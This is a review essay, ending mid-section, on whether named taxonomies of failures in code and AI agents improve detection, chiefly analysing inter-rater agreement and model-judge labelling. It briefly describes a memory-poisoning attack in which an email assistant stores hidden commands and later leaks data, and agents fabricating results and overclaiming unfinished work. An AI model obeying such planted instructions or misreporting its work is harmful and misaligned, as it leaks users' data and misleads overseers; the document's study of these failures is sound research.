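# Do Named Taxonomies of AI Failure Improve Detection and Prevention?

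## What failure catalogues are and what they promise

A failure catalogue is a list of named ways in which a type of system goes wrong, with a definition for each name. People usually call the list a taxonomy if it sorts the names into groups. Programmers have kept catalogues of bad software design since the late 1990s, and the makers and testers of AI systems now write their own. Microsoft published one of the first for machine learning in 2019 and another in 2025 for AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as running code or sending email, to finish a task. Evaluators use these lists to label what went wrong in a test. Red teams, the people or programs that try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the weaknesses, use them to decide what to try next.

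Having a name for a failure might help people notice it sooner or remember how another team dealt with it. Software engineers have had more than twenty years to test this idea on their own catalogues, while the best-known lists for AI agents are less than two years old, so software engineering is the natural place to look for evidence. In both fields, though, the effect of the names is hard to isolate. Entries usually come with a description, some examples and often a remedy, and a team that adopts a catalogue usually also sets aside time to look for failures, so the names may have little to do with any improvement.

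### Code smells and antipatterns

Programs in languages such as Java consist of classes. A class bundles data with the procedures that work on it, called methods. For example, a Customer class might hold a name and an address and have a method that prints a mailing label.

A code smell is a surface sign in source code that may point to a design problem. Kent Beck coined the term, and he and Martin Fowler set out the first catalogue in *Bad Smells in Code*, a chapter of Fowler's 1999 book on refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. Fowler could explain how to refactor but not when, so the catalogue described signs that code might need it. The first edition listed 22 smells, according to *Code Smells*, a course page for UCSB's CS156, and the second edition lists 24.

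Feature Envy is a typical entry. Suppose an Invoice class has a method that calculates a delivery charge by requesting the street, postcode, country and membership level from a Customer object, one after another. That series of requests is the sign of Feature Envy. The supposed harm is that a programmer who later changes how Customer stores an address must remember to change Invoice too, because data and the code that uses it usually change together. The cure is to move the method into Customer or, if only part of the method uses Customer's data, to extract and move only that part.

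The God Class, also called the Blob, comes from the neighbouring tradition of antipatterns, which are named design solutions that are common but usually cause trouble. William Brown and colleagues published a book of them in 1998. *A Large Scale Empirical Study of the Impact of Spaghetti Code* (Politowski, Khomh and colleagues, 2020) describes a Blob as a class that does nearly all the processing while the classes around it mostly hold data. The supposed harm is that too many responsibilities in one class are hard to understand and hard to change separately. To remove Blobs from their test programs, Politowski and colleagues split each one into several smaller classes and moved some of its methods elsewhere. Fowler and Beck's nearest entry is Large Class, which they recognise by too many variables or too much code and expect to lead to duplicated code. They advise moving variables that belong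 together, such as a deposit's amount and its currency, into their own class.

In principle, a code smell is a sign of a problem that a reader notices, and an antipattern is the flawed design itself. But researchers mix the two, and collections of labelled code smells often include the Blob, which is an antipattern.

Both entries describe smells, not bugs. In *Code smells, explained*, Bergmann (2026) quotes Fowler's definition of a smell as "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the ...", so a smell doesn't always indicate a deeper problem. Beck writes in *Code "Smells"?* that code earns money by working now and loses future money by being hard or unsafe to change. A smell is therefore a kind of forecast, and a program full of smells can still work without a fault.

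The forecast also needs judgement. Fowler and Beck note that some well-known designs, such as the Strategy and Visitor patterns, deliberately separate behaviour from data so that programmers can vary the behaviour easily. A method in such a design can show every sign of Feature Envy and still be in the right place. Fowler and Beck also decline to give thresholds. Even in the second edition, they hold that "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition" and leave readers to develop their own sense of how many lines are too many. *DACOS* (Nandani, Saad and Sharma, 2023) illustrates the difficulty this creates for a rater, meaning a person or model that decides whether a category applies to a case. Every developer will call a method of 500 lines too long, but developers will disagree about one of 80 lines, depending on the language, the team's experience and local habits. This looseness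 suits a book meant to prompt thought, but it suits measurement much less well, and most research on smells has been measurement.

### Catalogues for AI systems

The AI catalogue most similar to the smell catalogue is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It covers systems in which several agents, each typically a language model with a role such as planner or tester, work on a task by exchanging messages. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived the taxonomy from traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote, did and received during a run. They used six expert annotators and more than 200 tasks run on seven popular frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups.

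| Group | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a constraint or requirement of the task |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role and may act like another agent |
| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes steps it had already finished |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out and the agent falls back to an earlier state |
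| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents carry on because they do not recognise that they should stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without good reason, with a possible loss of progress |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective |
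| | Information withholding | An agent has information that matters to the others and does not pass it on |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The agents stop before they have met the objective |
| | No or incomplete verification | The system skips all or part of the check on its result |
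| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but is not good enough to catch the error |

These are mostly behaviours that a reader can point to in a trace. The list doesn't mention attackers or victims. Judging from the table alone, raters may have trouble telling some failures apart, since a lost history and a reset conversation can look much alike from outside. Even so, *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a study of how multi-agent systems cope with unfamiliar kinds of task, uses MAST to describe the error patterns in its traces.

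A list of behaviours also reflects assumptions about the systems it came from. MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private context and act for different people. Step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset have no counterpart in these teams because those modes depend on a shared process. The teams also have failures that MAST has no category for, such as when agents never discover a capability that another agent has.

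Security catalogues mostly name attacks. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its top-ten lists of software vulnerabilities, released a top ten for agentic applications, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of the entries to real incidents. In Agent Goal Hijack, attackers use hidden prompts to steal data through an assistant. Seven other entries cover tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. Only the remaining two, Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents, plainly describe failures that could occur without an attacker.

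People who record AI incidents need different lists, because they start from a report of something that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) sorts the existing schemes by whether they classify why an incident occurred or what damage it did. Among the schemes for causes, Goals, Methods, and Failures records a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that led to the misbehaviour, and marks each label as known or potential. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository classifies events by who or what caused them, whether on purpose, and at what stage. For harms, the framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The MIT repository also has a taxonomy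 of harms, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts several of these schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. None of these schemes yet covers the whole database.

Different catalogues can classify the same event differently. Microsoft's 2025 *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes an attack on an email assistant with a memory. The attacker hides commands in an ordinary-looking message, and the assistant stores them, later recalls and obeys them, and leaks data. A red teamer would call this memory poisoning, while someone reading the trace with MAST might see only task derailment. Microsoft attributes the failure to the lack of any check on the meaning and context of what goes into memory. The harm is a breach of confidentiality.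 All four descriptions can be true at once, but they are useful to different people. The red teamer can turn the name of the attack into a test, and an evaluator can count the behaviour without knowing its cause. The engineer needs the cause, and a regulator deciding which incidents deserve attention will look first at the harm.

Microsoft's list mixes causes, behaviours, attacks and harms. It divides 27 failure modes into safety and security failures, and also into those found only in agents and those already known from other AI systems. "Incorrect permissions" is a cause, "hallucinations" a behaviour, "memory poisoning and theft" an attack, and "organizational knowledge loss" a harm. The whitepaper lists eight effects separately, but knowledge loss appears there too. This mixing probably doesn't matter to a team brainstorming about a new design, but anyone who adds up the labels can count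 one event two or three times.

### From a name to fewer failures

The makers of these catalogues promise a good deal. Fowler and Beck tell the reader to identify the smell and then try the suggested refactoring. Sotiropoulos and colleagues offer a shared language and practical mitigations. Microsoft recommends its list for designing agents, for probing systems before launch, and for ideas on detection and response. Put together, the case that a taxonomy helps is a chain of separate claims:

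1. Different people who look at the same case give it the same name.
2. Teams can therefore count cases, and the counts are comparable.
3. A person or a program can detect new cases.
4. The named thing does harm, or at least predicts it.
5. A search that follows the list finds failures that testers would otherwise miss.
6. The name leads to a repair that works.
7. The failure then stops coming back.

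The first claim is about reliability, which means whether different raters give the same case the same label. Raw agreement is a poor measure of it, because most failures are rare and two people who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time. Researchers therefore tend to report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

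Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 classes and each flag 10 of them as God Classes, with 5 flags in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 90%. If each had flagged 10 classes at random, both would flag a given class with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. This describes the reviewers better than the 90% does, because when one of them flagged a class, there was only an even chance that the other had flagged it too.

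Detectors are usually measured by recall, the share of real failures that they flag, and precision, the share of their flags that are real failures. If 10 of the 100 classes really are God Classes, and a tool flags 20 classes including 8 of those, its recall is 80% and its precision 40%. But someone has to decide which classes really are God Classes, and when reviewers agree weakly, these scores become less reliable. If we treat the first reviewer's labels as the truth and score the second reviewer as a detector, the second gets 50% on both measures, but may be no worse a judge than the first. A program that scored 95% on the same labels would mostly have learned the first reviewer's preferences.

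A category is valid if it picks out something real that matters, such as later faults or harm. Raters can agree on a category without it being valid. For example, they could agree perfectly on which classes have names beginning with M, but nobody would learn anything about the quality of the code from that label. Validity without agreement is harder to achieve. If raters apply a label almost at random, many of the cases under it don't belong there, so its link to harm will look weak in the data even where the underlying idea is sound.

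Losses also add up from one step to the next. If a detector finds 60 of every 100 harmful failures, engineers draw the right repair from the label in half of those cases, and four in five repairs hold, then 24 of the 100 failures are permanently fixed. A study of any one step could still accurately report that the catalogue was useful, since no single step did terribly.

Counting failures, or comparing them between two systems or two years, requires people to agree on how to classify them. Searching for failures, however, requires much less agreement. A red teamer who reads "memory poisoning" and then tries to plant an instruction in an assistant's memory does not have to agree with anyone about the borderline cases. Microsoft added seven categories in its 2026 revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, and described the result as a threat modelling tool rather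 than a compliance checklist, which is a modest claim and perhaps the easiest to fulfil.

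## Whether people agree on what counts as an instance

Counting failures requires deciding borderline cases. When researchers asked programmers to make such decisions about well-known code smells, the programmers mostly disagreed. Published agreement on AI failures is usually considerably higher, though much of the difference seems to come from how people measured agreement.

### Agreement on code smells

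Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection*, surveyed programmers and researchers about five classes from Apache Lucene, an open-source Java search library. They picked classes that were candidates for God Class, Feature Envy, both or neither. Respondents got a short reminder of the two definitions and a link to the code, then said which of the code smells, if any, each class had. The 92 usable responses came from 20 countries.

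The respondents showed no statistically significant agreement on either smell. Dropping the 19 people who had no experience with smells made the agreement on God Class significant, but with a kappa of only 0.019. The full group can't have agreed much either, because a test that detects a kappa of 0.019 would hardly miss a large one. Agreement was highest among Europeans with some experience of smells, whose kappa of 0.24 on God Class is still only "fair" on the usual scale. Alkharabsheh and colleagues suspect that this group included more specialists, since they had emailed researchers who had published on smells, most of whom were in Europe.

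Five classes is a small sample, and a different five might have given different results. The team also ran more than 100 tests on different subgroups, so a few would have been significant by chance. That is a reason not to rely much on their odder findings, such as slight agreement about Feature Envy among novices but not among experts.

In *Do you see any problem?*, Lima, Costa and colleagues got similar results for test smells, which are signs of poor design in the code that programmers write to test other code. They showed 18 developers and seven data scientists pieces of real test code in which researchers had already identified one of ten smells, and asked whether they saw any issue that called for refactoring. Kappa never rose above 0.28 and was below 0.10 for most of the smells. Depending on the smell, between 10 and 17 of the 25 participants answered yes, so the group was often split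 almost evenly. One participant saw a problem in every piece of code, and another saw none.

But Lima and colleagues deliberately withheld the definitions of the smells. They measured whether programmers notice the same problems unprompted, which is the situation a catalogue is supposed to improve. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how consistently people can apply a definition they have been given.

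Raters who did work from a fixed list agreed more. In *Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?*, Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues (2024) re-examined the labels behind GLITCH, a tool that checks scripts for setting up servers automatically. It looks for nine security smells, such as passwords typed directly into a script. Seven graduate students had labelled 241 scripts, with three raters per script, and their labels produced a list of 378 smelly lines. At least one of the three raters dissented on 46.3% of those lines.

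The 46.3% makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because it includes every line on which even one of the three raters dissented. The published counts imply that when one rater flagged a line on the list, a given colleague had flagged it with the same name about four times in five. That rate overstates their agreement, though, because a line normally needed two matching votes to get onto the list. The disagreement also affects how accurate GLITCH appears. Of its 153 warnings counted as false alarms, 46.4% were on lines where at least one rater had also flagged something.

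Masoumzadeh and colleagues contrast their 46.3% disagreement rate with a rate of 1.6% for four Java smells, including the Blob and Feature Envy, and conclude that smells in ordinary code are less ambiguous. The two rates don't seem comparable, because the Java rate appears to count only samples to which reviewers gave different smell names (20 of 1,235), while the server-script rate also counts a rater who flagged nothing as disagreeing. The Java result may only mean that two people who both see a smell rarely give it different names. That is compatible with the poor agreement in the Lucene survey about whether a smell is there.

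### Why programmers disagree

Missing thresholds cause trouble with test smells, as they do with long methods. For example, a test has Assertion Roulette if it contains several unexplained checks, making it hard for a programmer to tell which one failed. The definition doesn't say how many checks count as several. When Lima and colleagues asked for reasons, seven participants cited the length of the test, two cited duplicated code, and one cited how the test handled errors.

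Fixing a number makes one rater consistent, but other raters may fix a different number. Alkharabsheh and colleagues found such disagreement when they ran five detection programs over 12,587 Java classes. The programs unanimously flagged only 24 as God Classes, and one of them, JDeodorant, flagged 856 that no other program did. In a smaller comparison, inCode and inFusion gave identical answers, but the same company had built both programs on an earlier tool, so their agreement reflects that shared origin and is very little evidence about God Classes.

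Other definitions depend on context that a rater may not have. A rater judging Feature Envy, for example, has to know whether the designer separated the method from its data on purpose. In an earlier experiment that Alkharabsheh and colleagues review, 46 master's students agreed well on whether a method was too long or had too many parameters, but poorly on Feature Envy. They also agreed poorly on whether a method needed refactoring, perhaps because that depends on what each student expected to happen to the code later.

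People can disagree about whether something is a problem even when its sign is easy to see. A Sleepy Test contains an instruction to pause for a set time, which anyone can find by searching the code. Yet participants in the test-smell study hardly agreed about such tests. Presumably some knew that pauses make tests unreliable, while others saw the pause as a quick way to wait for an outside event.

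Two names can also fit the same instance. In one of the server scripts, a line sets a username to "root", the traditional name of the administrator's account. Two raters labelled it "admin by default" and the third "hard-coded secret". Both labels are defensible, since the account has full rights and its name is written into the script, but the catalogue had no rule for choosing between them. Masoumzadeh and colleagues recommend adding a rule to use "admin by default" whenever both apply.

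Some disagreement comes from inattention. On six of the 378 lines, only GLITCH's first author had flagged anything. One of those lines contained an unencrypted web address in plain view, which the other two raters had apparently overlooked. The first author also missed the "admin by default" smell in scripts that ran database commands as root. A second reading might catch such oversights, but sharper definitions wouldn't help much.

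There is little evidence that experienced programmers agree more than less experienced ones. In the test-smell study, the more experienced participants reached a kappa of 0.18 at most and the less experienced 0.23. In the Lucene survey, people with more than five years' experience and some knowledge of smells reached 0.044 on God Class, and it made no difference whether people worked in industry or at a university. Alkharabsheh and colleagues describe a small Finnish company where the lead developers noticed more structural smells while the other developers noticed more duplicated and unused code. So experience may change what people notice without making them agree more.

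Getting raters to reason in the same way looks more promising. Lima and colleagues found that participants who gave the same reason for their answers usually agreed more, with a kappa of up to 0.63 for tests that handle errors by hand. But this finding is partly circular, because the researchers took the reasons from participants' justifications of their answers, and two people who both complain that a test is too long have probably both said that it has a problem. A fairer experiment would teach one method to a random half of the raters and compare agreement within each half.

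### Agreement on AI failures

Masoumzadeh and colleagues advise raters to share their knowledge before labelling and to meet afterwards to resolve disagreements. Several makers of AI catalogues have done something like this, and two published their figures from before and after.

For MAST, Cemri and colleagues first had three annotators independently label five traces using a draft of the list. Their kappa was 0.24, the same as the best subgroup's in the God Class survey. The annotators then went through their disagreements and rewrote, split, merged, added and deleted categories until they agreed on all five traces. Their kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The 0.88 usually quoted for MAST is the average of these last two rounds.

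Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, went through a similar process with a catalogue of 65 failure types. For each failure they also recorded who or what was responsible, the stage of the work at which it arose, and the ability involved, such as reasoning or acting. Kappa in their pilot was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases, so they wrote rules for these. For example, when a call to an outside tool fails, the rater attributes the failure to the agent if it made up a wrong argument, and to outside conditions if the request was valid but the service was down. If the tool returned garbled data and the agent also didn't check it, the rater can mark the failure as mixed.

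Li and colleagues then brought in a second annotator, who practised on separate cases and could not see the earlier labels. This annotator labelled 150 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems, and 80 from research papers. Agreement with the original labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the question and the source.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, catalogued 45 ways agents fail when they carry out a scientific study from first idea to written report. Three experts labelled 50 traces, revising the list between rounds, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85 by the fifth round. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used public reports of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, such as classmates making fake nude images or a school's weapon detector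 mistaking a bag of chips for a gun. They tested their agreement on 150 of the incidents.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked their raters the simpler question of whether an agent operating a phone had completed its task. The table also includes AgentRx, a method for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong, and SymFail, a set of labelled failure traces.

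| Study | Cases | Raters, and when they were compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 5 traces per round, 3 rounds | Three annotators from the project, before discussion in each round; they revised the list after round 1 | Kappa 0.24, then 0.92 and 0.84 |
| AgentRx | 30 traces | Human annotators | Mean kappa 0.89 |
| Fei and colleagues | 50 traces | Three experts, in the fifth round of labelling and revision | Kappa 0.85 |
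| Jiao and colleagues | 150 incidents | Two members of the team, before discussion | Alpha 0.73 for type of harm and 0.67 for failure mode; kappa 0.58 for worst-case flags |
| Li and colleagues | 150 failures from GitHub, 80 from papers | Original annotator and a second one working blind, after revision of the codebook | Kappa 0.65 to 0.71 for GitHub, 0.61 to 0.79 for papers |
| SymFail | 536 traces | Human annotators | Kappa 0.62 for the main category |
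| Wang and colleagues | 931 traces | Nine graduate students, two to four per trace, before discussion | 88.4% raw agreement on success or failure |

The rows do not all use the same measure. Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle missing labels. The 88.4% for phone agents is not corrected for chance. Since 52.8% of the runs were successes, two raters guessing in that proportion would agree about half the time, so the equivalent kappa is roughly 0.77. The 88.4% also measures agreement only on whether a run failed, not on what to call the failure.

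Jiao and colleagues interpret their figures more cautiously than is common. By the convention they follow, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Their alpha for failure modes is at the bottom of the tentative range, so they call every finding that depends on failure modes provisional. If we applied the same thresholds to kappa, most of Li and colleagues' results would be tentative at best, and SymFail's main category would fall short.

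### Why the AI figures are higher

Calibration probably explains a large part of the gap. The two AI projects that published their initial agreement scores started between 0.24 and about 0.4, near the top of the range for smells. The smell researchers gave their raters a short reminder or nothing, then used their first answers. If the 92 people in the Lucene survey had discussed Feature Envy over several rounds, they would surely have agreed more.

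A higher kappa after calibration may mean that the team wrote better definitions, which anyone can now use, or that the raters learned each other's habits, which they can't pass on in a codebook. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give the finished codebook to people who didn't help write it and have them label new cases. The second annotator in the workflow study came closest to this, and the kappas there were 0.61 to 0.79, lower than the 0.84 to 0.92 in MAST's later rounds. But the workflow catalogue is much longer than MAST's list of 14 categories, so outsiders might do better with MAST.

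It also matters whether raters get new cases after a revision. Cemri and colleagues drew new traces for every round, so their raters could not rely on remembering earlier decisions. Fei and colleagues seem to have used the same 50 traces throughout. If so, their 0.85 partly reflects the three raters' memory of four rounds of discussion, and it may overstate how well they would agree on new traces.

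Researchers often rate instances for their own catalogues. They know what each category is for and have usually discussed the difficult cases before anyone calculates a kappa. Like inCode and inFusion, they may agree because their judgements have a common origin. But authorship alone doesn't ensure agreement, since GLITCH's first author labelled every server script and still cast 59.4% of the dissenting votes on scripts in one of the three languages. Agreement probably depends more on whether the raters have worked out their interpretation together than on whether they wrote the catalogue.

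The small samples are another reason for caution. Among the rows about types of failure, every figure above 0.80 comes from 50 traces or fewer, while SymFail's 536 traces gave 0.62. Small samples make kappa vary more by chance, though they don't by themselves raise it. With 14 failure modes and five traces, each MAST rater makes 70 yes-or-no decisions per round. If two raters each say yes 14 times and disagree on two decisions, kappa is 0.91. If they disagree on four, it is 0.82. So two decisions could account for a gap as large as the one between MAST's second and third rounds.

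This variability can bias the published figures if a team keeps revising its list until kappa looks good and then stops, because some teams will stop after a lucky round. Cemri and colleagues guarded against this by running another round with the same list after they reached 0.92. Kappa fell to 0.84, as one would expect if luck had played a small part, but that is still a very good result for a team that started at 0.24.

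Fei and colleagues report that their experts agreed more easily on failures that leave evidence behind, such as code that contradicts the final report. In one of their examples, an agent did competent work but left brackets out of its results file, so the scoring program couldn't read it. Spotting this takes little judgement. In another, an agent announced that its analysis contradicted a published finding, but the apparent contradiction came from a tenfold error in its units. They classify this as a lack of scepticism, which a rater can only identify by deciding how suspicious a competent researcher would have been. They treat the whole group of categories that includes it as less reliable.

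The smell studies suggest a limit to this explanation. Everyone can see how large a class is, yet the Lucene respondents could not agree on what was a God Class. Visibility seems to help more when a label depends only on whether something is present than when the rater has to decide how much is too much. MAST has both kinds of category. For example, a rater can see that an agent repeated a step but must still judge whether the repetition was needless.

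Raters also have an easier task when someone has already found the failure. Li and colleagues first had a language model split the reports into steps, checked the boundaries by hand, and calculated kappa only for steps they had already judged to be failures. The raters in the study of child-related incidents likewise started from reports of harm or a credible risk of it. In the smell studies, people had to decide whether anything was wrong at all. That is closer to what an evaluator does with a new trace, so the kappas for naming known failures may overstate how well evaluators would agree when they also have to find the failures.

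### What high agreement does not show

An overall kappa can hide unreliable categories. Jiao and colleagues found the least agreement where a system broke the norms of its setting and raters also had to consider whether someone had failed to comply with governance rules. Raters also had trouble separating improper use from malicious use. A reader who wants to know what share of incidents involved malice needs to know how well raters agreed on that distinction, which the alpha of 0.67 for all failure modes together doesn't measure.

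Agreement within one team also doesn't mean that another team would classify failures the same way. Fei and colleagues illustrate each category with a real case and acknowledge that some cases would fit other categories. Their example of goal drift is an agent that kept rebuilding a simulation around a better metric until it ran out of time, and they note that this also looks like poor use of its budget. Three experts can agree to call it goal drift, while a second laboratory could agree on the other label. Both would report a high kappa, but their failure counts would not be comparable.

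A high kappa also doesn't mean that the list covers the failures people encounter. Li and colleagues took 50 random failures from their collection and judged that 39 had no suitable category in MAST. Their collection includes failures of single agents and outside services, which MAST was never meant to cover. Raters who apply MAST to such a collection could agree almost perfectly and still leave most of the failures uncategorized.

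## How labels become reported failure rates

People seldom label more than a few hundred traces by hand, but an evaluation of several AI models can easily produce thousands of failures. Evaluators therefore often leave most of the labelling to a model judge, a language model that reads each failed answer or trace and assigns it one category. They then compare the share of each model's failures that falls into each category. For example, *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, assigns every failed run one of five categories. The stronger models most often fail by producing the wrong output, and the smallest ones by running out of steps.

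Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) take a careful approach in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. Two panels of people labelled 182 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.66. The team then revised a judge's instructions over 14 rounds, until the judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.51, and had it label about 6,000 runs. The judge could give a run up to three categories, and the team reported separate rates only for the six categories on which the judge's kappa was at least 0.5. The 0.51 may be a little high for new runs, because the team measured it on the same 182 runs they used to tune the instructions.

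Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, first used a simpler design and got a striking result, but then found that the procedure had produced much of it.

### One failure, several categories

Twelve models attempted school-level maths word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records and 1,546 failures. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read each question, the correct answer and the model's output, and looked for evidence of three kinds of failure. In Compositional Collapse, the model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it. In Reasoning Drift, it starts correctly and then makes an error that makes the remaining steps wrong. Format Instability covers broken output formats. Failures with no evidence of any of these went into a leftover category.

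The judge could find evidence for several categories in one answer. To get a single label, Beesetty's program checked the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. It checked Collapse first, and Collapse came out as the most common failure in all twelve models.

But 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. Suppose a worker's hourly pay rises at noon in a problem, and a model writes this down but then uses the morning rate for the whole day. The model has dropped a detail it recorded, and it has also started correctly and gone wrong later. When Beesetty checked Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six orders of the three tests, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

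Two of the models show how this works:

| Model | Failures | Evidence for more than one category | Largest category with Collapse checked first | Largest category with Drift checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-r1:32b | 117 | 30.8% | Collapse, 64.1% | Drift, 53.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12b | 175 | 57.1% | Collapse, 78.3% | Drift, 74.3% |

The order in which evaluators check the labels can reverse a comparison between models, even when the underlying verdicts are identical. If they check Collapse first, Mistral-Nemo has a larger share of Collapse than Deepseek-r1. If they check Drift first, a failure counts as Collapse only if it shows no sign of Drift, and the shares are about 21% for Mistral-Nemo and 33% for Deepseek-r1.

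Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of it, which doesn't depend on the order. The weakest models do inflate the overlap between categories. Without the four of the twelve that solved fewer than 10% of the problems, the share of failures with more than one category falls to 38.7%.

Sharper definitions might reduce such overlap, but some of it seems unavoidable. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on real scientific requests, 94% of the runs with fabricated results also carry the overclaiming label. An agent that reports unfinished work as complete will naturally both fabricate results and overclaim.

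Researchers who count code smells have long had to deal with overlap. Politowski and colleagues cite a study of 395 projects in which 59% of the smelly classes had more than one smell. The usual solution is to report each smell separately. In *The Influence of Code Smells in Efferent Neighbors on Class Stability* (2026), 19% of 287,580 classes have at least one smell, while the rates for the individual smells add up to about 28%. Reporting them separately avoids having to choose one smell for each class, but the rates aren't shares of a whole, so they can't go into a pie chart of why systems fail.

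### The judge and the native speakers

Reporting every label removes the tie-break, but the judge still has to apply each label correctly. To test this, Beesetty had native speakers, one per language, review 179 of the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The reviewers and the judge almost always agreed on whether an answer was right (kappa = 0.932). For the 142 answers the reviewers considered wrong, they also said whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

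| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, or 50.7%. The judge labeled 66.2% of the answers Collapse, and the reviewers labeled 36.6% Collapse. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen Collapse for 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% of the answers and rejected it for 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4%, for about 45.7% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.093, which is barely better than chance.

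Beesetty tested one possible explanation, that Collapse is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, by asking a second native speaker of each language to label the same 142 answers. On the 121 answers that both speakers gave a definite label, the kappa between them was 0.659, while neither speaker's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094. The second speakers marked the other 21 answers as unclear. Counting all of those as Collapse lowers the kappa between the two speakers to 0.467, which is still far above either speaker's agreement with the judge.

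So people could apply the category. Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' exact instructions. On the 106 answers that Claude and both reviewers gave a definite label, Claude's kappa with the second reviewer rose from 0.147 to 0.636, almost as high as the agreement between the two reviewers. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197. The problem was therefore mostly Claude's original instructions, not the category or the model.

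The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. First, the original told the judge to count details that a model had noticed or invented, while the reviewers' version mentioned only noticing. Second, the original asked for evidence of every category in every answer, which may encourage a judge to find some, while the reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about answers they already considered wrong. Third, the reviewers had a worked example and the judge did not. Fourth, the original told the judge to assess each answer against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so we don't know which mattered most. The shared example may also have led the people and the model to the same narrow reading, and a different example might have produced different labels.

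*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found that instructions affect which runs a judge flags. It did so without human labels, by planting known faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. Some of these faults, such as paying a refund without checking the customer's eligibility, leave the final reply unchanged. When a judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it flagged runs with such faults 69 percentage points more often than the clean runs they came from. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones.

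More detailed instructions are not always better, though. For runs that ended because the agent ran out of time, Shi and colleagues' judge reached a kappa of 0.48 with a short definition of the category. When they added an elaborate passage telling the judge to prioritize timeouts over other categories, it stopped choosing timeouts and kappa fell to zero.

### A mistranslated problem

Overall, Beesetty's judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of reviewers did. Most of the excess came from three languages, and Beesetty found a broken test item by reading the Bengali answers.

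The problem asks what percentage of 900 puppies have spots. In the intended version, each of a man's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies count, along with 99 others, and the answer is 801/900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so a model that reads them correctly will count only the 99 and answer 11%. No model scored a point in either language on this problem or its variant.

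The judge could see the 89% and treated the missing puppies as a detail that the model had noticed and then dropped. Of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers that people also reviewed, the judge labeled 27 as Collapse, while one group of reviewers found it in four and the other in eight. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the model had treated the man's puppies as unspotted because the text didn't mention spots. A table of failure rates would have made the translator's mistake look like a weakness in how models reason in Bengali.

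When Beesetty excluded the group of problems that included this one, the judge found Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers did. Their totals were now similar, but their kappa rose only to 0.180 because they still disagreed about which answers showed Collapse.

### Agreement between judges, and labels made by rules

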